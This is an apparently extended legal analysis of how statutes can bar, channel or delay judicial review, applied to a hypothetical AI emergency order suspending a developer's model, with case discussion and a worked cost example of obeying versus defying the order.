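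Nobody knows exactly how much review these limits allow Congress to bar. In a footnote to *Bowen*, the Court quoted the scholar Gerald Gunther's statement that "all agree that Congress cannot bar all remedies for enforcing federal constitutional rights". Scalia answered in *Webster* that, at most, this protects access to state courts, with an appeal to the Supreme Court. State courts may offer little protection in practice, because it is doubtful that a state judge can order a federal official to do anything. Even on Scalia's view, a clause that also closed state courts might be unconstitutional.

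### Why *Boumediene* gives a developer little help

In *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008), the Supreme Court struck down a statutory provision that stopped federal courts from hearing habeas corpus petitions from foreigners detained as enemy combatants at Guantánamo Bay. A habeas petition demands that the government justify holding someone. By five votes to four, the Court held that the prisoners had a constitutional right to habeas and that the limited review Congress offered instead was not an adequate substitute.

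The decision rests on the Suspension Clause, which forbids Congress to suspend habeas except when public safety requires it during a rebellion or invasion. The Constitution does not similarly guarantee that a business can get an injunction. Habeas is a way to challenge custody, and switching off a model does not detain anyone. The Court applied this distinction in *Department of Homeland Security v. Thuraissigiam* (2020), where a detained asylum seeker wanted a new chance to apply for asylum. The majority held that the Suspension Clause protects a means of seeking release and did not guarantee him the further review he wanted.

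The Guantánamo statute also barred other lawsuits about detainees' treatment, and *Boumediene* did not strike down that part. The D.C. Circuit enforced it in *Al-Zahrani v. Rodriguez* (2012) against the families of two men who had died in the prison, although the families' claims for damages relied partly on the Constitution. A developer can quote *Boumediene* on the courts' role in checking the other branches, but its holding would matter only if the government detained someone, such as an engineer who refused to shut down the model.

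### Three clauses in court

The bar on reviewing public health emergency declarations, in the PREP Act of 2005, is the broadest of the three. It covers "any action by the Secretary" under the subsection on declarations. Court cases involving the Act have mostly been suits between private parties, especially those brought by families of nursing-home residents who died of Covid-19. In *Maglioli v. Alliance HC Holdings* (2021), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia sent such suits back to state court, refusing to defer to the health department's opinion that they belonged in federal court. The bar thus protects a declaration from direct challenge but does not let the department decide every question that follows from it. This limit matters less to an AI developer, who would want to challenge the order itself.

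The bar on review in foreign investment cases is a closer match, because it shields orders aimed at named companies. The President may block or undo a foreign purchase of an American business if the purchase threatens national security. Under the statute, the President's actions and findings "shall not be subject to judicial review". In 2012 Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought four small firms that were planning wind farms in Oregon, near airspace that the US Navy used for training. President Obama ordered Ralls to sell the firms, though the company had seen none of the evidence.

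The district court dismissed the claims that Obama had exceeded the statute and had treated Ralls unequally, because both would have required a judge to examine his reasons. The court let Ralls argue that the government had denied the company due process. In *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), the D.C. Circuit agreed that the clause did not bar that claim, because a judge could examine the procedure without second-guessing the finding of danger. Ralls won the right to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. But the ruling came 22 months after the order and did not require the President to reverse it.

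Under the border-barrier clause, the Homeland Security Secretary may waive any legal requirement that, in the Secretary's "sole discretion", stands in the way of building barriers quickly. Congress expressly allowed challenges to these waivers, but only for "a violation of the Constitution". A challenger must file in a district court within 60 days. The losing side cannot go to an appeals court and can only ask the Supreme Court to take the case, which it may refuse to do. Constitutional challenges have repeatedly failed, usually because judges rejected the argument that Congress had given the Secretary its own power to make law.

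Two rulings from 2019 differ on how far the clause reaches. California and several environmental groups argued that the statute did not cover some barrier projects. The federal appeals court in San Francisco held in *In re Border Infrastructure Environmental Litigation* that it could hear this claim because the claim did not arise from a waiver, and then ruled for the government. In *Center for Biological Diversity v. McAleenan*, Ketanji Brown Jackson, then a district judge in Washington, read the clause more broadly and held that it barred a claim that the Secretary had exceeded the waiver power.

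### Ending a lawsuit that is already under way

Congress can also bar review after a court has ruled against the government. The federal appeals court in Richmond had several times thrown out permits for the Mountain Valley Pipeline, which carries natural gas about 300 miles from West Virginia into Virginia. In June 2023, as part of a deal to raise the federal debt limit, Congress approved the remaining permits and provided that "no court shall have jurisdiction" to review them, "including any lawsuit pending in a court". The one exception allowed the D.C. Circuit to hear claims that the new section was invalid or that an agency had exceeded its authority under it.

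The Richmond court nevertheless halted construction in July while it considered whether Congress could do this. The Supreme Court lifted the stays later that month without giving reasons, and the Richmond court dismissed the cases in August. The pipeline opened in 2024.

Congress could do the same to a developer that had just won a stay of an AI emergency order. The law would have to pass both houses, which makes it harder to abuse than a standing bar that an official can rely on from the first day. But Congress would be acting after it knew which company was winning. The developer could argue that a law aimed at it alone was an unconstitutional bill of attainder, a legislative punishment of a named party without trial. *Robison* protects this kind of constitutional challenge to the statute itself.

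### A one-sentence bar on AI orders

A drafter who borrowed from these models might write the following sentence for the hypothetical AI statute:

> No court of the United States or of any State shall have jurisdiction to review any determination made, or any order issued, by the Administrator under this section.

The factual complaint fails at once because, under *Patel*, courts cannot review questions such as whether the government's testers had switched off the model's safeguards. *Mullin* also rules out arguing that the Administrator ignored the evidence. A judge could not correct the mistake even if it were obvious and the Administrator privately admitted it.

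The outcome of the ultra vires complaint is harder to predict. An express bar rules out the narrow claim that survives the export exemption. But this bar protects only orders issued "under this section", and the section lets the Administrator suspend a model's release. The developer would argue that an order forbidding the developer's own staff to use the model is not that kind of order. The D.C. Circuit accepted this way of reading a bar in *Amgen v. Smith* (2004), a Medicare case, where it held that a court must first decide whether the agency's action is the kind Congress shielded from review.

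If the argument succeeds, the developer gets more review than it would have had under the export exemption, because an order outside the bar would face ordinary APA review. The government would reply that any claim that an order exceeds the Administrator's power could be framed this way, and that *Mullin* bars all non-constitutional claims. That reply would be stronger than the developer's argument if the Administrator had misjudged how much danger the statute requires, but it is weaker here because the order does something that the section never mentions. A drafter could bring most such orders within the bar by extending it to any order "issued or purportedly issued" under the section.

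The developer's speech complaint survives because the sentence does not mention the Constitution. The government would cite the district court in *Ralls*, which refused to hear a claim of unequal treatment because deciding it would have meant reviewing the President's reasons. The developer would answer that *Webster* allowed a constitutional challenge to an official's decision even though the statute left that decision entirely to him. *Webster* is the stronger authority, but motive would still be hard to prove.

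The structural complaint survives most easily, because a judge can decide it without reviewing any determination about the model. *Ralls* also suggests a fifth complaint, a due process claim that the developer could bring if the Administrator gave it no notice and withheld even the unclassified test results. In an emergency, though, a court might accept disclosure shortly after the order instead of before it.

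If the drafter added "including any claim arising under the Constitution", a judge could no longer save constitutional claims by reading the sentence narrowly. The judge would have to decide whether Congress can close every court in the country to a company that says an official is punishing it for its speech. The government would rely on Congress's control of the lower courts, *Patchak*, and O'Connor's opinion in *Webster*, and the developer on the Fifth Amendment and the footnote in *Bowen*. The developer probably has the better case, since the order takes away the use of its own property and no state court remains open to it. However, the judge would have to settle that question before reviewing the order, and the model would stay off in the meantime unless the court granted a stay.

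## Implied channeling: the Thunder Basin test

A statute can keep a developer out of federal district court without mentioning district courts. Suppose Congress provides that anyone subject to an emergency order may have a hearing at the agency and then appeal to a federal appeals court. The general statute that lets district courts hear cases under federal law remains in force, but a district judge may well dismiss a suit against the order on the ground that Congress would not have created a special review process if challengers could bypass it.

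Implied channeling is milder than a total bar because a court eventually hears the case, so the presumption in favour of judicial review gives the challenger little help. This is a problem for an AI developer because an emergency order may expire before the court hears the case.

### A coal company that sued early

The test comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Thunder Basin Coal Co. v. Reich* (1994). In 1990 the workers at a non-union coal mine in Wyoming chose two employees of a miners' union, neither of whom worked at the mine, to represent them during federal safety inspections. A regulation required the company to post the representatives' names. The company believed this would help the union recruit, and that labour law entitled it to keep union organisers off its property. It sued in district court before the government had issued any citation, and won an injunction.

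The mine safety statute gave a company 30 days to contest a citation before an independent commission, followed by an appeal to a federal appeals court. It did not mention suits filed before a citation. Justice Blackmun asked whether an intention to keep such suits out of the district courts was "fairly discernible in the statutory scheme". He found that it was, because the commission's procedure covered every violation of the statute and the statute allowed only the government to sue in district court.

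The history supported the same conclusion. Under an earlier law, companies could contest their fines from scratch in district court, where cases stalled and the fines went unpaid. In 1972 a dam collapsed at a mine in West Virginia and killed 125 people. The government had assessed more than $1.5 million in penalties against that mine and collected nothing.

Blackmun then asked whether the company's claims belonged in the commission's procedure. The labour-law claim did, because it depended on the mine statute's inspection provisions, and the commission had recently decided the same question in another company's case. The company also claimed that making it wait for judicial review denied it due process, which an appeals court could address even if the commission could not. The Court did not think the wait would be very harmful, because the commission could temporarily suspend most orders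 and no fine was due until the appeals court had finished, a protection that an emergency statute might not offer.

### The three factors

Courts still ask Blackmun's two questions. The first is whether Congress meant to displace the district courts, and a detailed agency procedure followed by an appeal is usually enough to show that it did. A drafter who wants to keep district court review available can weaken that inference with a saving clause, which preserves other legal remedies. Such a clause helped the drug companies in *Abbott Laboratories*.

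On the second question, whether the scheme covers this particular claim, judges consider three factors:

1. Would closing the district court leave the challenger with no meaningful review by any court?
2. Is the claim "wholly collateral" to the scheme, meaning that it concerns something other than the matters the agency decides there?
3. Is the claim outside the agency's expertise?

A "yes" to any of these questions favours district court jurisdiction. Most constitutional claims get mixed answers, and two Supreme Court cases show how much the outcome depends on the details.

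In *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010), the board had begun investigating an accounting firm. The firm argued that the board's members were so protected from dismissal that the President could not control them. Only decisions of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises the board, could go to an appeals court, and many of the board's actions never led to an SEC decision. To reach a judge, the firm would have had to incur a sanction deliberately and risk severe punishment if its argument failed. The Supreme Court refused to make the firm "bet the farm" and allowed it to sue in district court. The claim was also collateral because the firm objected to the board's existence, not to its auditing standards.

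The Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Elgin v. Department of the Treasury* (2012). The government had fired Elgin for failing to register for the military draft, and he argued that the draft law violated equal protection because it left out women. Civil service law sends dismissals to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an agency that hears federal employees' appeals, and then to a specialist appeals court. The Court held that Elgin had to begin at the board even though it might have no power to strike down the draft law, because the appeals court had that power and could reinstate him with back pay.

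*Elgin* also limited the rule from *Webster v. Doe* that Congress must speak explicitly to bar constitutional claims. That rule applies only when a statute would deny those claims any judicial review. Somewhat perversely, a developer can take a constitutional claim straight to district court under a total bar that doesn't mention the Constitution, but may have to wait for the appeal under a less restrictive statute that offers a hearing and an appeal.

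### Objecting to the tribunal itself

*Axon Enterprise, Inc. v. FTC* (2023) decided two cases together. In the first, the SEC had charged Michelle Cochran, an accountant, with failing to complete auditing checklists. An administrative law judge, an official who conducts hearings inside an agency, fined her $22,500. The Supreme Court then held in another case that the SEC's judges had been appointed unconstitutionally, and the SEC ordered a new hearing before a properly appointed one. Cochran sued to stop the second hearing, arguing that these judges were still too well protected from dismissal. Axon, a maker of police equipment, made the same argument against the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which had challenged its purchase of a competitor. Axon also objected that the FTC acted as both prosecutor and judge.

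Justice Kagan, writing for eight justices, accepted that Cochran and Axon could eventually appeal to a court with power to cancel an unlawful order, which is normally enough. But they objected to having to appear before an illegitimate decision-maker, which the Court called a "here-and-now injury". Axon would have suffered that injury even if it had won before the FTC. No appeal could repair it, because "a proceeding that has already happened cannot be undone."

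The other two factors easily favored the challengers as well. Whether an agency may hold hearings at all is a separate question from whether someone broke the rules on audits or mergers, and neither agency had special knowledge of the separation of powers. Kagan limited the holding to challenges to the tribunal itself, since the expense and disruption of a long agency hearing do not justify going to court early.

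Justice Gorsuch agreed that Cochran and Axon could sue but wanted to abandon the three factors. He reasoned that Congress had given district courts jurisdiction over federal claims, no statute had taken it away in these cases, and judges had no authority to infer that Congress meant to. He asked what a court should do when the factors conflict, and answered, "You get to guess." The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court in New Orleans, had faced such a conflict in 2022. Although an FBI agent had no other meaningful way to get some of his constitutional claims about his security clearance reviewed, the court kept the claims out of district court because the other two factors favored channeling.

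Gorsuch's practical criticism is harder to answer. Cochran had spent more than four years, and Axon three, finding out which court could hear their constitutional claims, and no court had yet ruled on those claims. The agency hearings that defendants are trying to avoid also seem to favour the agency. Gorsuch cited figures showing that the SEC won 90 percent of contested cases before its own judges from 2010 to 2015, against 69 percent in federal court. The SEC may have kept its stronger cases in-house, so the gap does not prove bias, but it explains why defendants fight so hard over where a case begins.

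Justice Thomas joined Kagan's opinion but wrote separately to question whether these schemes are constitutional. Under them, the agency finds the facts, and the appeals court must accept those findings if the evidence reasonably supports them. Thomas thought that when the government wants to fine people or take their property, the Constitution probably requires a court to decide the whole case from the start. An AI emergency order backed by fines of $1 million a day could easily be challenged on that ground. But no other justice joined his separate opinion, and existing precedent allows Congress to have the agency decide first.

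### When the statute names the court

The three factors matter only when Congress has not stated its intention explicitly. Landowners in the path of the Mountain Valley Pipeline learned this after *Axon*. Other opponents had already challenged the pipeline's permit in the D.C. Circuit, and the energy regulator filed its record there in 2018. Under the Natural Gas Act, that filing made the court's jurisdiction over the order "exclusive". In 2020 the landowners, including Cletus and Beverly Bohon, sued in district court, arguing that Congress could not constitutionally let the regulator give a private company the power to take their land.

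The D.C. Circuit held in 2022 that the Bohons had sued too late. The Supreme Court ordered it to reconsider in light of *Axon*, and in February 2024 the D.C. Circuit reached the same result in *Bohon v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*. Cochran and Axon had sued before the agencies had issued any order to challenge, a stage the statutes did not address. The Bohons challenged an order that was already before an appeals court, and the statute explicitly made that court's jurisdiction exclusive. The D.C. Circuit held that this barred their suit even though they had taken no part in the earlier case.

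A developer under an emergency order is closer to the Bohons than to Cochran, since the order exists from the first day. If an AI statute used the Natural Gas Act's wording, the developer could lose access to the district court if someone else, such as a customer like Legion, petitioned the appeals court and the agency then filed its record.

Banking law has an even broader clause. Except where the statute provides otherwise, "no court shall have jurisdiction" to interfere, through an injunction or in any other way, when a regulator issues or enforces a notice or order. Cornelius Burgess, a former bank chief executive in Texas, had been fighting the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) since 2014. Like Cochran, he had obtained a second hearing before a properly appointed judge. He then sued to stop the agency from issuing its final order, arguing that its officials were too well protected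 from dismissal and that he was entitled to a jury.

A district court granted an injunction on the jury claim. In August 2025 the Fifth Circuit reversed in *Burgess v. Whang*, an opinion by Judge Wiener. Because the clause expressly barred district court jurisdiction, the court did not apply the three *Thunder Basin* factors. Justice Gorsuch had cited the same clause in *Axon* as an example of Congress stating its intent plainly. Burgess relied on *Webster*, but Wiener, following *Elgin*, answered that an appeals court could hear the constitutional claims once the FDIC proceeding had ended.

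The court decided *Moats v. National Credit Union Administration Board* on the same day. Jeffrey Moats, the former head of a Texas credit union, argued that Congress had to name the general jurisdiction statute before it could withdraw the jurisdiction that statute granted. The court refused to require "magic words". Moats's other argument, that *Axon* had recognised a right not to face an unconstitutional tribunal and that a right needs a remedy, is the best objection to both rulings. If a later appeal cannot undo an illegitimate hearing, as Kagan wrote, then a clause that permits only a later appeal leaves that injury with no remedy in any court.

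The Fifth Circuit's view nevertheless fits the Court's decision in *Axon* better. Kagan inferred what Congress intended from two statutes that did not address the point, and she did not hold that the Constitution guarantees an immediate lawsuit. Until the Supreme Court holds that it does, a drafter can probably send even structural claims through the agency by saying so expressly in the statute.

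Banking law allows more judicial review of emergency orders than this clause suggests. A bank that receives a temporary cease-and-desist order has ten days to ask a district court to suspend it while the agency proceedings continue. Congress thus barred most challenges in district court but allowed them for orders that take effect before a hearing. An AI statute that copied the bar without this exception would restrict review considerably more than banking law does.

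### When the agency cannot hear the case

Channeling rests on the assumption that the agency that first hears a claim is functioning. A lawsuit that the National Association of Immigration Judges (NAIJ) filed in 2020 has been testing that assumption. Immigration judges are Justice Department employees, and the suit challenges a policy restricting what they may say publicly about immigration. A district court dismissed the case in 2023 because, as in *Elgin*, civil service law required the complaint to go to other agencies first.

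By the time the Fourth Circuit ruled in June 2025, President Trump had removed the Special Counsel, who investigates employees' complaints, and two members of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which lacked a quorum. The court agreed that the association's claims belonged in the civil service scheme, but it doubted that the scheme was still working as Congress had intended and sent the case back for the district court to find out. A post on Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, argued for this approach under the first factor, on the ground that Congress could not have meant to let a President end all review of employees' claims by disabling the board.

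On 26 May 2026 the Supreme Court reversed the Fourth Circuit in *Margolin v. National Association of Immigration Judges* (2026). The unsigned opinion faulted the Fourth Circuit for deciding the case on a theory that neither side had raised. It did not decide whether district courts can hear claims again when the agency assigned to review them stops functioning properly. Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Barrett, rejected that theory, writing, "Statutes change only when Congress changes them". In *Bonus 230*, the law professor Vladeck thought that Barrett's vote could have "massive consequences" for other lawsuits against the administration.

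The Fourth Circuit then dismissed the case in August without deciding whether the policy violates the First Amendment, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Fourth Circuit Dismisses Challenge to Government Policy Silencing Immigration Judges*. On 17 November the association, represented by the institute, asked the Supreme Court to take the case again, on what the institute's *Immigration Judges Return to Supreme Court* calls "a more focused question". The association argues that employees should be able to challenge such speech restrictions directly in court even if the civil service agencies are working properly. It also says that appeals courts now disagree on the subject, as *'Gagged' immigration judges return to Supreme Court* (Wagner, 2026) reports.

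The law on disabled agencies remains open. Thomas is right that removing officials does not change a statute. But implied channeling is an inference about what Congress wanted, and one of the three factors is whether a challenger will get meaningful review. A judge can consider under that factor whether anyone is in office to hold the first hearing, without treating the text as changed. The argument is much weaker against an express clause, which leaves less to infer.

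A new AI agency could run into this problem if it could issue emergency orders before appointing anyone to hear challenges to them. After *Margolin*, a developer facing such an order should raise the point in its first filing, because judges may not raise it on the developer's behalf.

### The four complaints under a silent statute

Suppose the hypothetical AI statute lets the developer contest the Administrator's order before an agency hearing officer. The Administrator then issues a final decision, and the developer may appeal to a federal appeals court. The statute does not mention district courts.

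The developer would probably lose on the first question, whether Congress meant to displace district courts, because Congress typically uses this arrangement to do so. The Supreme Court treats SEC and FTC procedures as exclusive for ordinary claims even though those agencies judge their own cases. The developer therefore has a weaker argument in the fact that the hearing officer works for the Administrator, while the commission in *Thunder Basin* was independent of the department that issued the citations. It has a stronger one if an emergency order can expire after 45 days without a final decision, because there may then be nothing to appeal and the developer can compare itself to the accounting firm in *Free Enterprise Fund*. A careful drafter would close that gap by letting the developer appeal the emergency order itself.

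The *factual complaint*, that the testers had switched off the model's safeguards, almost certainly has to go to the agency. The hearing exists to resolve such complaints, so this one isn't collateral, and the agency has expertise in judging test results. That leaves the developer to argue, under the first factor, that an appeal in six months would not be meaningful review because the order lasts 45 days and nobody will repay the lost revenue.

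Several states made a similar argument in *New York v. Trump*, a D.C. Circuit case about cuts to mail services before the November 2020 election. They said the Postal Service should have sought an advisory opinion from its regulator first. The regulator could take 90 days to act on a complaint, and the states wanted an answer before people voted. A district court granted them an injunction and later a final judgment. The D.C. Circuit threw out the judgment and declined to create a general exception for irreparable harm, since that would let challengers escape the time limits Congress had set.

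In a footnote, however, the court left open whether the states could have gone to district court at the injunction stage, when the election was only months away. A developer seeking an urgent stay would rely heavily on that footnote. The postal statute's deadline is also worth copying. If the regulator does nothing for 90 days, the complaint counts as dismissed, which should give the challenger a dismissal to appeal. A similar rule with a limit of a few days would reduce the harm an AI agency could do by delaying or by having no hearing officers.

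The *ultra vires complaint* also belongs before the agency. Whether the power to suspend release covers use by the developer's own staff is a question about the agency's statute, like the coal company's question about inspections. The appeals court would eventually decide it without deferring to the Administrator. Because the appeal is an adequate route to court, the developer could not bring the narrow ultra vires suit that remains available despite the export exemption.

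The *speech complaint* is the contested one. The government would rely on *Elgin*, in which a constitutional claim had to go through the agency first because an appeals court could grant relief afterward. The speech complaint is also hard to separate from the evidence about the model. Deciding whether the Administrator was punishing the chief executive's criticism requires asking whether the danger explains the order and why a quieter rival did not receive one. The hearing officer might also cancel the order on factual grounds, leaving no need to decide the constitutional question.

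The developer would make the same argument as the immigration judges. NAIJ (2026) argued in a brief to the Supreme Court that *Elgin* concerned dismissals, for which the statute guarantees judicial review, while its members were challenging a restriction on speech before anyone had enforced it. The judges' complaint also reaches the board only if the Special Counsel agrees to pursue it, according to *Immigration judges make First Amendment appeal to Supreme Court* (Gooding, 2026). Even a successful appeal would not undo the judges' silence if they had been afraid to speak while waiting for it.

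The AI developer's version of this argument is weaker because its statute guarantees an appeal and the order takes away a model without forbidding anyone to speak. Executives may well keep quiet, though, while the Administrator controls their product. The developer has a better argument about evidence, since proof of motive would be in officials' emails, the hearing officer works for the person accused, and an appeals court in such a scheme usually can't collect evidence itself. Under current law, the government would probably still win.

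The *structural complaint* has the best chance of avoiding channeling. The developer argues that it should not have to defend itself in the tribunal of an Administrator whom the Senate never confirmed. A later appeal cannot undo the hearing, the objection has nothing to do with biological weapons, and an AI agency has no special expertise in appointments. All three factors favour the district court, as they did in *Axon*.

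But the remedy the developer requests matters, because *Axon* protects a challenger from an illegitimate proceeding. If the developer asks the district court to cancel the suspension order, the government will answer that this is ordinary review of an order, which an appeals court can provide later. Asking the court to stop the hearing is safer, but it would leave the model switched off. To get the order cancelled too, the developer would need to persuade the judge that the order and the hearing are parts of the same unlawful exercise of power. *Axon* did not have to decide that point because neither agency had issued a final order.

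Winning might not end the matter. Cochran and Burgess each successfully challenged an improperly appointed judge, then received a second hearing before a properly appointed one. Similarly, the President could appoint a new Administrator with the Senate's consent, who could then reissue the order. A developer also would not have years to litigate which court to use. The FRONTIER Act bill would avoid part of that dispute because it expressly carves out structural claims.

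## Delaying review while penalties run

A legislature can also expressly postpone judicial review until the government sues to enforce an order or the recipient has finished obeying it. The recipient can reach a judge sooner only by disobeying and letting the fines accumulate. A developer that can't risk those fines will obey, and by the time a court rules, the model may have lost most of its value.

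### Penalties too heavy to test

The constitutional limit on such schemes comes from a dispute about railway rates. In 1907 Minnesota cut the rates that railways could charge for passengers and freight. A railway that thought the new rates unconstitutionally low could charge more and defend itself when the state prosecuted. But each ticket sold above the limit was a separate felony, punishable by a fine of up to $5,000, up to five years in prison, or both. Agents who broke the freight law risked 90 days in jail each time. Shareholders of the Northern Pacific railway sued to block the rates instead.

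In *Ex parte Young* (1908), the U.S. Supreme Court held the penalties unconstitutional whether or not the rates were too low. Justice Peckham reasoned that a law in effect bars a company from court if its fines and prison terms are severe enough to deter the company from suing.

Peckham protected challengers from penalties only where a law's validity depends on a complicated technical fact that nobody has yet examined at a hearing, such as whether a rate leaves a railway a reasonable return. He did not extend this protection to ordinary criminal laws. An AI emergency order resembles a railway rate because its lawfulness may depend on a technical finding of danger that the developer had no chance to contest. Later decisions let legislatures keep heavy fines as long as a company that had reasonable grounds for its challenge does not have to pay them.

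### General Electric's 68 orders

The federal hazardous-waste statute relies on that exception. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can issue a cleanup order when a site may pose an "imminent and substantial endangerment" to health or the environment. A company that receives an order can do the work, ask for reimbursement and sue if the EPA refuses. Or it can disobey and wait for the EPA to sue. In 2010, disobedience could cost $37,500 a day for up to six years, or about $82 million. If the EPA cleaned up the site itself, a court could add damages of up to three times the cleanup cost.

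General Electric had received at least 68 of these orders and expected more. It argued that no sensible company would risk such penalties, so the EPA was in effect taking its money without a hearing. In the D.C. Circuit's *General Electric Company v. Lisa Perez Jackson* (2010), Judge Tatel disagreed, because a company could get a hearing before spending anything by refusing to comply and forcing the EPA to sue. It would then pay fines only if the court found the order proper, found that the company had disobeyed "willfully" and "without sufficient cause", and decided that a fine was appropriate. The court would also decide, without deferring to the EPA, whether the company was responsible for the pollution.

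General Electric's expert counted 75 instances of non-compliance among the 1,638 most recent recipients of the orders, a rate of 4.6 percent. The US Chamber of Commerce, which supported the company, took the low rate as proof of coercion. The rate is also consistent with Tatel's suggestion that companies might obey because they thought the orders were sound, given that the EPA has to publish its plans and take comments first.

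The decision is good authority for an AI statute that copies the whole arrangement, but an emergency order would lack some of that arrangement's protections. Officials who act at once cannot take comments first. A company wrongly ordered to pay for a cleanup can recover its costs, but a developer that loses 45 days of sales to a mistaken order generally cannot recover them. Letting a company get to court by disobeying is also more tolerable when the danger is buried waste, because the EPA can clean up the site itself and bill the company. If a developer keeps running a model that does help people build weapons, the danger continues until a judge stops it.

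The government would answer that an emergency justifies more pressure. The EPA argued that its scheme was constitutional at least in emergencies. The district court accepted this as an alternative ground, but the D.C. Circuit did not decide the point.

General Electric also complained that an order lowers a company's share price, damages its brand and raises its borrowing costs as soon as the EPA issues it. Tatel held that due process does not protect a company against the market's reaction. A developer forbidden to sell would have a stronger claim, because the order itself would cause its lost sales.

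The D.C. Circuit let General Electric challenge the statute and the EPA's general practices without waiting for enforcement, because the bar covers only review of an "order" and the company was not asking the court to cancel one. A developer could similarly ask for a ruling that the Administrator holds office unconstitutionally. But if it did not ask the court to cancel the order against it, the model would stay off, and General Electric's case took ten years.

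### The Sacketts' lot in Idaho

General Electric tried to take its complaint to the Supreme Court and failed. A term later, according to SCOTUSblog, an Idaho couple won much the same victory there that GE had sought. Michael and Chantell Sackett had filled part of their two-thirds of an acre near Priest Lake with dirt and rock to build a house. The EPA declared the land a protected wetland, ordered them to restore it and refused them a hearing. The government calculated that they risked penalties of $75,000 a day, half for the pollution and half for ignoring the order. They could defend themselves in an enforcement case, but only the EPA could start one.

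In *Sackett v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2012), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously allowed the Sacketts to challenge an EPA compliance order immediately under the APA. The Clean Water Act did not expressly bar early suits, but the government asked the Court to infer a bar from the statute's design. The government warned that the EPA would use compliance orders less if recipients could challenge them. Justice Scalia replied that this is true of any reviewable action, and that the presumption of review is "a repudiation of the principle that efficiency of regulation conquers all". Unlike the coal company in *Thunder Basin*, the Sacketts had no agency appeal they could start themselves.

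*Sackett* therefore helps a developer when the statute imposes fines but provides no agency appeal and does not say when courts may review an order. It helps much less when the statute expressly delays review, as the hazardous-waste statute does, because the Court interpreted only the Clean Water Act. Justice Alito called the government's position "unthinkable" in a country that values due process, but no other justice joined his opinion.

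Justice Ginsburg joined the opinion on the understanding that it let the Sacketts immediately challenge the EPA's authority over their land but left open whether they could also challenge the order's terms at that stage. On her reading, the hypothetical developer could immediately dispute the Administrator's power over its staff's internal use of the model, but its complaint about the safety tests might have to wait.

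### Whether delay deters good challenges

*Delayed Judicial Review of Agency Action* (Inaraja Vera, 2019) argues that delaying review often prevents it altogether. A company that thinks an order is unlawful obeys anyway to avoid the fines. The agency then has no reason to sue, so no judge ever examines the order. This argument fits orders under the Clean Air Act better than those under the hazardous-waste statute, which lets a company that has obeyed sue to recover its costs.

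Inaraja Vera judges when such a scheme becomes unconstitutional by considering how severe the penalties are, whether a company that sues and loses can reasonably expect to escape them, and whether it can obey first and sue later without irreparable harm. In *Oklahoma Operating Co. v. Love* (1920), a case about laundry prices, the Supreme Court found penalties of $500 a day too coercive. That is roughly $6,300 in 2018 dollars, so $1 million a day would probably count as severe.

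The developer's chance of escaping the fines therefore matters a great deal. Tatel counted a judge's discretion over fines as a protection, but Inaraja Vera thinks it would do little to reassure a company deciding whether to disobey. On this view, a defence for companies that acted in good faith protects them better and keeps the hazardous-waste statute constitutional. The Clean Air Act lacks that defence for many orders, and the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Atlanta, held its scheme unconstitutional in *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Whitman* (2003).

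None of this protects a customer such as Legion, the company that sued over the June export order. *Ex parte Young* protects people who would face penalties for disobeying an order, and a customer isn't subject to one. If a delay clause allows review only in an enforcement case, the customer may never get to court.

The main reply is that early lawsuits would slow urgent action. The law professor Mendelson, in *SCOTUS Decision in Sackett v. EPA Weakens Government's Ability to Respond*, warned that the EPA might issue fewer orders after *Sackett* and that those it did issue might take much longer to go into effect. She wanted Congress to delay judicial review, at least when the environmental threat is urgent.

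Inaraja Vera answers that an order stays in force during a lawsuit unless a judge grants an injunction, which judges seldom do when the danger is serious and the challenger stands to lose only money. *Sackett* also did not lead to a large increase in cases. A broad search found about ten district court decisions a year mentioning compliance orders and the Clean Water Act, while the EPA was issuing 800 to 900 compliance orders a year under all its statutes.

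Those figures are weak evidence about AI. The same article predicts that companies will sue when obeying is very expensive, as it would be for the developer of a leading model, so a large share of AI orders might end up in court. The courts could handle these cases because there are so few leading developers. The greater risk is that a judge who has only a few days and incomplete evidence mistakenly suspends an order that was needed. That risk justifies a demanding test for stays, but it is a poor reason to stop developers from suing at all.

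### Obey or disobey: a worked example

To illustrate a developer's choice between obeying a suspension and defying it, suppose its model earns $400,000 a day after running costs. The Administrator suspends the model for 45 days and sets a fine of $1 million for each day of disobedience. The statute allows judicial review only when the government sues to collect the fines.

Obeying costs the developer 45 × $400,000, or $18 million, in lost income. Disobeying keeps that income but risks $45 million in fines, which the developer pays only if it loses in court. If its chance of winning is *p*, its expected fines are (1 − *p*) × $45 million.

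| Chance of winning | Expected fines if it disobeys | Income lost if it obeys | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $31.5 million | $18 million | Obey |
| 50% | $22.5 million | $18 million | Obey |
| 60% | $18 million | $18 million | Equal |
| 80% | $9 million | $18 million | Disobey |

A developer with a 55 percent chance of winning would obey, so an order that is probably unlawful would never come before a judge. A small company would want more than a 60 percent chance, because losing could bankrupt it. If the fine were $4 million a day, even a large company would need a 90 percent chance.

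The same fine might not deter a richer developer. If its model earned $2 million a day, obeying would cost $90 million. It could disobey, lose in court, pay the full $45 million fine and still be $45 million better off than if it had obeyed. A fixed daily fine can therefore deter small developers from testing an order while failing to make the largest ones obey it.

A good-faith defence, which helped satisfy the D.C. Circuit, makes it easier to get to court by reducing the expected fines for defying an emergency order. Suppose the developer in the table has a 50 percent chance of winning and, if it loses, a 50 percent chance that the judge excuses the fines. Its expected fines fall to $11.25 million, so it disobeys the order and gets its hearing.

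Immediate review avoids that problem. Suppose the developer obeys and sues on the first day, with legal costs of $1 million, and the judge rules on a stay after ten days, with a 40 percent chance of granting it. The developer loses $4 million while it waits and has a 60 percent chance of losing another $14 million. Including legal costs, its expected loss is $13.4 million, compared with $18 million if it obeys without suing. The developer therefore has reason to sue, and the model stays off while the judge decides.

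### When a model is current for only a few months

The example so far assumes a steady income. Suppose instead that rivals will overtake the model within six months, and that its daily income falls evenly from $800,000 at launch to nothing on day 180. It would still earn $72 million, the same as at a steady $400,000 a day. But a 45-day suspension that begins at launch would cost $31.5 million instead of $18 million. An order lasting a quarter of the model's commercial life would therefore take 44 percent of its income.

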